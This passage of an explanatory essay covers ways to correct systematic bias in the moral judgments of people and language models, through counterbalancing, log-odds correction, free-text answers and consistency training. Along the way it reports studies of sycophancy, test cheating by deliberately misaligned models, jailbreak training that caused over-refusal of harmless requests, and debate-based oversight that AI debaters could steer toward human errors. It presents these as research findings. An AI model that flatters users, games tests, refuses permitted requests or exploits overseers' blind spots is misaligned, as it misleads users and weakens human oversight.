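Each member is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. Any committee risks it when it divides a decision into separate questions, as *Noise* recommends, and then adds up the votes on each. The committee can avoid an arbitrary outcome by agreeing beforehand that only the vote on expulsion counts, though it may then be unable to give the pupil consistent reasons.

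## How can a systematic bias be corrected?

Averaging more answers to the same question does not remove a bias that they all share. Correcting it requires changing the question, adjusting the answers or changing the judge. Any of these can make conflicting verdicts agree, but someone still has to decide which verdict they should agree on.

### Asking the question both ways

Counterbalancing means asking a question in versions that push the judge in opposite directions, then combining the answers. In an earlier example, a model endorsed a doctor's plan 30% of the time when endorsing it meant "yes" and 90% of the time when it meant "no". Its counterbalanced rate is the average, 60%. The pull towards "no" cancels because it lowers one figure and raises the other.

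When a bias is strong, the counterbalanced figure still shows which course a model prefers, but understates how firmly. Suppose a model would endorse a plan 73% of the time without bias. On the S-shaped curve that Huang uses, a strong bias towards "no" could change this to 12% under one question and 98% under the other, which average 55%.

Counterbalancing cancels only the biases tied to whatever the researcher reverses. Swapping the letters on a list of options doesn't remove a preference for whichever option comes first. A small difference between paired answers also doesn't mean that a developer can stop counterbalancing. GPT-5.6-Luna, for example, had almost no yes–no bias but still favoured affirmative answers when letters replaced the words "yes" and "no".

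Developers can counterbalance their own questions but not the stories users type in. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva worry that a model's verdicts may then depend on how skilfully users present their side.

An institution can counterbalance the effect of wording in a group by giving each half a different wording. A panel of philosophers split between the "saved" and "die" wordings, for instance, would have chosen the gamble about 56% of the time, midway between the rates for the two wordings. This gives whoever writes the question less influence over the result, but it doesn't show that 56% of the philosophers would choose the gamble if they considered both wordings.

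### Estimating the pull and subtracting it

Asking every question twice doubles the number of queries. A method that needs fewer is to measure a model's bias once and then correct its answers to questions asked a single time. Zhao and colleagues did something similar in 2021, according to Huang, by estimating how strongly a model favours each answer word when there is no content to judge.

Adding a fixed number of percentage points doesn't correct a systematic bias, because the same bias shifts close calls far more than easy ones. In the table, a bias towards "no" lowers a model's endorsement from 50% to 23%.

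| Case | Endorsement without bias | Measured endorsement | After adding 27 points | After adding 1.2 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 50% | 23% | 50% | 50% |
| Easy case | 98% | 94% | 121% | 98% |

The last column uses log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of endorsement. On this scale the S-shaped curve becomes a straight line, so the same correction works in both cases. The correction requires a measured probability strictly between 0 and 1. If a model answers "no" in every run, its measured log-odds are minus infinity, and adding 1.2 does not change them.

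The estimate also has to fit the model, the reasoning setting and the case. Huang concludes that "no fixed discount corrects a one-form score", because models differ in their mixture of biases. Huang's forecast of Claude Haiku 4.5's bias was close on average but poor for individual dilemmas. Subtracting such a forecast would improve a score averaged over many dilemmas but could make some individual verdicts worse. The forecast would also go out of date, since GPT-4o's answers to one prompt changed noticeably within nine days.

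### Avoiding the biased format

If a bias depends on the words "yes" and "no" or on a list of options, a researcher can stop using them. Huang tested two ways of doing this, one of which was to ask for acceptability ratings. These varied much less with the form of the question than the yes–no answers did. Depending on the model and its settings, differences between dilemmas accounted for 79–97% of the variation in the ratings from a single version of the question.

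The other way was to have each model read a dilemma and two courses of action, then state in its own words what it would do. A second model read the reply and, without judging the dilemma itself, recorded which course the first model had chosen or that it had made no clear choice.

Huang collected 23,035 free replies and had models from two families classify them. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. In all 159 disagreements, one classifier found a choice and the other found none. Reordering or renaming the classifiers' options did not reverse any choice they recorded. Between 1% and 2% of replies made no clear choice, and Huang recommends sending such cases for review instead of forcing an answer.

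Huang then correlated each model's free-text decisions with its ratings across dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87, the same as between the free-text decisions and the counterbalanced yes–no answers. Squaring 0.87 gives 0.76, so the free-text decisions share about three-quarters of their variation between dilemmas with each of the other two methods.

That is good evidence that the methods rank dilemmas alike, but a correlation doesn't reveal a constant shift. If writing freely made a model slightly more cautious about every dilemma, the correlation would stay the same. All three methods also used the same stories, so an omission bias that depends on the story would affect them all.

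Free replies can also introduce a bias. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models favoured the narrator, and often gave no verdict, when they received a post without instructions. Huang's models had to choose between two stated courses of action, which probably explains why nearly all of them chose one. Removing the answer options therefore seems safer when the question still asks for a decision.

### Training a model to answer alike

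These methods correct a model's answers without changing the model. Consistency training instead fine-tunes the model to give the same answer to prompts that differ only in irrelevant details.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022–23, to be less swayed by answers that users suggest. They first recorded the model's reasoning and answer to a plain factual question. Then they added a remark in which the user suggested an answer, and trained the model to respond to this version with its earlier reasoning, so nobody had to supply correct answers. They chose the suggested answer at random, so the model could not learn simply to contradict the user.

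They then tested the model on new kinds of questions and on eight biases that the training had not covered. For most biases, the table shows how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt steered it toward that answer. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, it shows how often the model changed its answer. A control model had extra training on its own answers to plain questions.

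| What the prompt contained | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| An example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Two options in a different order | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained biases | 43% | 38% | 27% |

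Training against one bias thus reduced several others, though about a third of the average improvement also appeared in the control. It did not reduce the effect of the order of the options or make answers more consistent across paraphrases. The scatter across paraphrases rose slightly, from 1.01 to 1.10 bits, where one bit is the scatter of an even split between two answers.

Chua and colleagues point out that their method needs a version of the prompt without the bias. They could delete the user's suggestion, but they could not write a list of options without an order. Yes–no bias poses the same problem, since neither "Do you approve?" nor "Do you oppose?" is free of it. A developer could perhaps train the model's answers to both questions towards its counterbalanced answer or its free-text decision.

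Newer models still benefit, though less if they already resist users' wrong suggestions. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used the same method on Google models to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinions. After training, the share of general-knowledge questions on which the model resisted a user's wrong suggestion rose from 67.8% to 79.5% for Gemma 3 27B, and from 86.0% to 89.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

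Irpan and colleagues also trained models to resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to grant requests it would normally refuse. On one test, jailbreaks succeeded against Gemini 67.8% of the time before training and 2.9% afterwards. But correcting this bias made the model refuse too much. On a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. They expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training would fix this, but did not test it.

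They warn that the method assumes the model behaves well on the plain prompt, and that a model that doesn't could become consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found evidence for this in models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Two consistency methods reduced cheating on tests by 49 and 55 percentage points but increased the rate at which models confirmed a user's wrong arithmetic by 10 and 19 points.

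Africa and Mani attribute the increase to their models' initial sycophancy. Even the answers to plain prompts were often sycophantic, and training copied this fault to other prompts. The 19-point increase is better established than the other, since only 2 of 20 runs improved with that method, compared with 7 of 20 for the other. On average across their consistency methods, models with prior chat training became no more sycophantic, so the danger may be greatest for models without it.

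None of these experiments tested moral dilemmas, and most of the questions had known answers.

### Correcting people

People can't be quickly retrained on thousands of examples, so attempts to correct human bias usually rely on warnings, expertise or a second look. In the framing experiments with philosophers, none of the three removed the effect of the wording.

Showing people both descriptions should work better, because they no longer have to imagine the one they haven't read. In the same experiments, wording had less effect on people's answers to the second story they read, but perhaps only because they wanted to match their first answer. If so, their answers became more consistent but still depended on which wording they read first.

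The trolley cases show the same danger. Showing people both Push and Switch did not cancel the order effect, because everyone had to read one of them first.

A fairer procedure would put both descriptions in one sentence, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 will die", or let people revise both verdicts at the end. Even then, people may deliberately keep their verdicts different, as many students did after reading both endings of the tennis story. Training them to give matching verdicts would mean trying to change their moral view.

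### Which verdict should stay?

Omission bias is an example of this problem. Suppose a dying patient asks a doctor to help him die sooner. Someone judges that it would be wrong for the doctor to give a lethal injection but acceptable to leave a fatal infection untreated, although the patient's wishes, the doctor's motives and the outcome are the same. These judgments need correcting only if the difference between acting and not acting is irrelevant, and even then the person could become consistent either by accepting both or by condemning both.

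All three positions get a perfect score on a consistency test that is based on the judge's own view of what matters. Choosing between them requires an argument about killing and letting die, and no amount of data about the judge's answers can provide one.

A numerical correction has the same problem. The models that Cheung and colleagues tested chose the altruistic option 99% of the time when it required no action, and about half of the time when it did. Counterbalancing would give a rate of about 75% for both, which is convenient but no more morally justified than two other targets. A developer who wanted models to match people would aim for about 50%, and one who thought that people should nearly always help others would aim for 99%.

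*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* gives the example of a self-driving car that is about to hit three pedestrians and could swerve to hit one. A car with a bias towards inaction will stay on course. Removing the bias does not make the car neutral, because it must still hit someone and its designers must decide whom.

For some biases the choice is easy. Hardly anyone would defend a preference for the letter "B", and a verdict given before the user offers an opinion is usually a better guide than one given afterwards. The choice is hardest for omission bias and other biases that some people would defend as moral views.

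A model can also pass a consistency test by ignoring the cases. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trained models to make their verdicts on a whole set of rules agree with their verdicts on the individual rules. Qwen3-8B became much more consistent, but it then answered "yes" to almost every question about a whole set. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, became more consistent without defaulting to "yes".

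Greater consistency does not necessarily improve judgment in moral advice either. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model then compared its own arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it preferred. If its preference reversed when the two arguments swapped places, the comparison counted as a tie. The table shows results on dilemmas, advice posts and fables not used in training.

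| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Posts where the model sided with the narrator from both points of view | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Fables whose moral the model identified | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the order of the options affected the model's verdicts half as much, but the model was no less swayed by who told the story and slightly worse at finding the moral. Some of the changed verdicts may be occasion noise, because the model sampled its answers. The experiment also used only one small model and one training run per method. Still, a test of option order alone would have shown a clear improvement.

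Checking a model's answers against each other will miss errors the model repeats. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) counted such errors in 23,170 sets of answers from models acting as judges. In 5.24% of the sets, the answers were highly consistent but wrong. In more than three-quarters of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three versions of the question, so a majority vote could not have corrected it.

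Forcing a model to stick to one moral theory can make its moral judgments less accurate. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models that kept to one theory on their own while reasoning were slightly more accurate on tests of moral judgment. But requiring them to do so lowered their accuracy by 7 percentage points. The first result is probably due to easy cases, which a model can judge correctly without switching theories.

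### When human verdicts become training labels

Developers often use human judgments as the standard for the right verdict when they train models. Random errors in these judgments cause some problems, but shared biases are much harder to correct.

Suppose people label acts as wrong (+1) or acceptable (−1), and each label is reversed by chance with probability q. An act that deserves +1 then gets an average label of

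(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

and one that deserves −1 gets the opposite. Every difference that the model has to learn shrinks by the factor 1 − 2q, while the scatter of the individual labels stays about the same. The scatter of an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the weaker signal takes roughly

1 / (1 − 2q)²

times as many labels. If 10% of labels are wrong, that is about 1.6 times as many. If 30% are wrong, it is 1 / 0.4², or 6.25 times. At 50%, the labels carry no information and no number is enough.

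Retest studies give a rough estimate of q for moral verdicts. If errors are random and equally common in every case, two labels from the same person disagree with probability f = 2q(1 − q), and the formula becomes 1 / (1 − 2f). In the study of sacrificial dilemmas, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint within a week, which would require about 1.4 times as many labels. For the hard kidney choices, where people contradicted themselves about 20% of the time, the figure would be about 1.7 times. Human occasion noise can therefore be overcome with fairly few extra labels, even on difficult cases.

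A shared bias changes the signal rather than weakening it, so extra labels only make a model more certain to learn the bias. Suppose that lethal injections and untreated infections each deserve condemnation in half of all cases, but omission bias leads people to condemn 70% of the injections and 30% of the untreated infections. With a hundred labels for injections, a model's estimate might be off from 70% by as much as nine points. With a million, it would be within about a tenth of a point of 70%, still about 20 points above the correct rate.

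A developer can't tell the bias from a moral principle using the labels alone, because both are regular patterns that help predict what people will say. More labellers won't help if they share the bias. The developer has to ask a different question, or find labellers without the bias.

Irving (2025), a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Scalable oversight refers to methods people could use to supervise AI systems on work too complex for them to check in full. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions, and people answer the smaller questions the argument depends on. Irving notes that sampling enough answers deals with noise, but that to avoid systematic errors, the debate must reach its conclusion through other questions.

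He assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. The system arguing against a claim may then replace any of the human answers, up to that share. In theory, the claim wins only if some argument for it survives these replacements. For example, an argument against leaving the infection untreated could rely on the patient's chance of recovery and on doubts about his consent. If the argument depended entirely on what people think about acts and omissions, the opponent could overturn it.

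Irving acknowledges that even if people are wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions, the debaters may steer the argument so that most of the questions come from that 1%. In the comments on his post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure ε when the questions have no known answers.

Irving replies that larger or more expert teams with more time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the method stopped producing useful work, then lower it a little, an option he admits "isn't amazing". The first suggestion assumes that experts don't share the bias, but philosophers shared both the framing effect and the order effects, so expert teams may be a poor check on moral questions.

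### When can people and models correct each other?

If a person and a model make different mistakes, those mistakes will be among the cases where they disagree. Suppose each gets 20% of cases wrong, and every case has two possible verdicts, one of them right.

| How their errors are related | Both wrong | They disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 32% |
| Correlated (0.5) | 12% | 16% |
| Identical | 20% | 0% |

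As their errors become more alike, the two disagree less and so seem more reliable, while more of their errors go unnoticed.

Yes–no bias is a promising case for people and models to correct each other. Cheung and colleagues asked the question both ways round, and this affected people much less than the models, so people could catch many of the models' reversals. Models can help people in return. A program can give a model the two wordings in separate sessions and show a person how the model's verdict changes, and the person can then consider whether their own verdict would have changed too.

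Other biases are harder to correct because people and models share them. Both favour inaction in some dilemmas, and both tend to blame driverless cars. If models side with the narrator of a quarrel because people rewarded them for it, asking similar people to check the verdicts won't help much. The other party to the quarrel would be a better check, since they are biased in the opposite direction.

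Having different biases is also not enough if the person can't recognise the model's errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems doing AI safety research may make mistakes unlike human ones, and that training will tend to leave the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch. The same could happen with moral advice. If raters penalise obvious contradictions but miss subtle flattery, training will remove only the contradictions.

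People may also lose some of their current advantage as checkers. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues re-examined earlier evidence for simple oversight methods and concluded that the methods had probably worked partly because the human evaluators knew things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve. In moral cases, people may keep an advantage longer when they know those involved in a quarrel or can ask them what the story left out.
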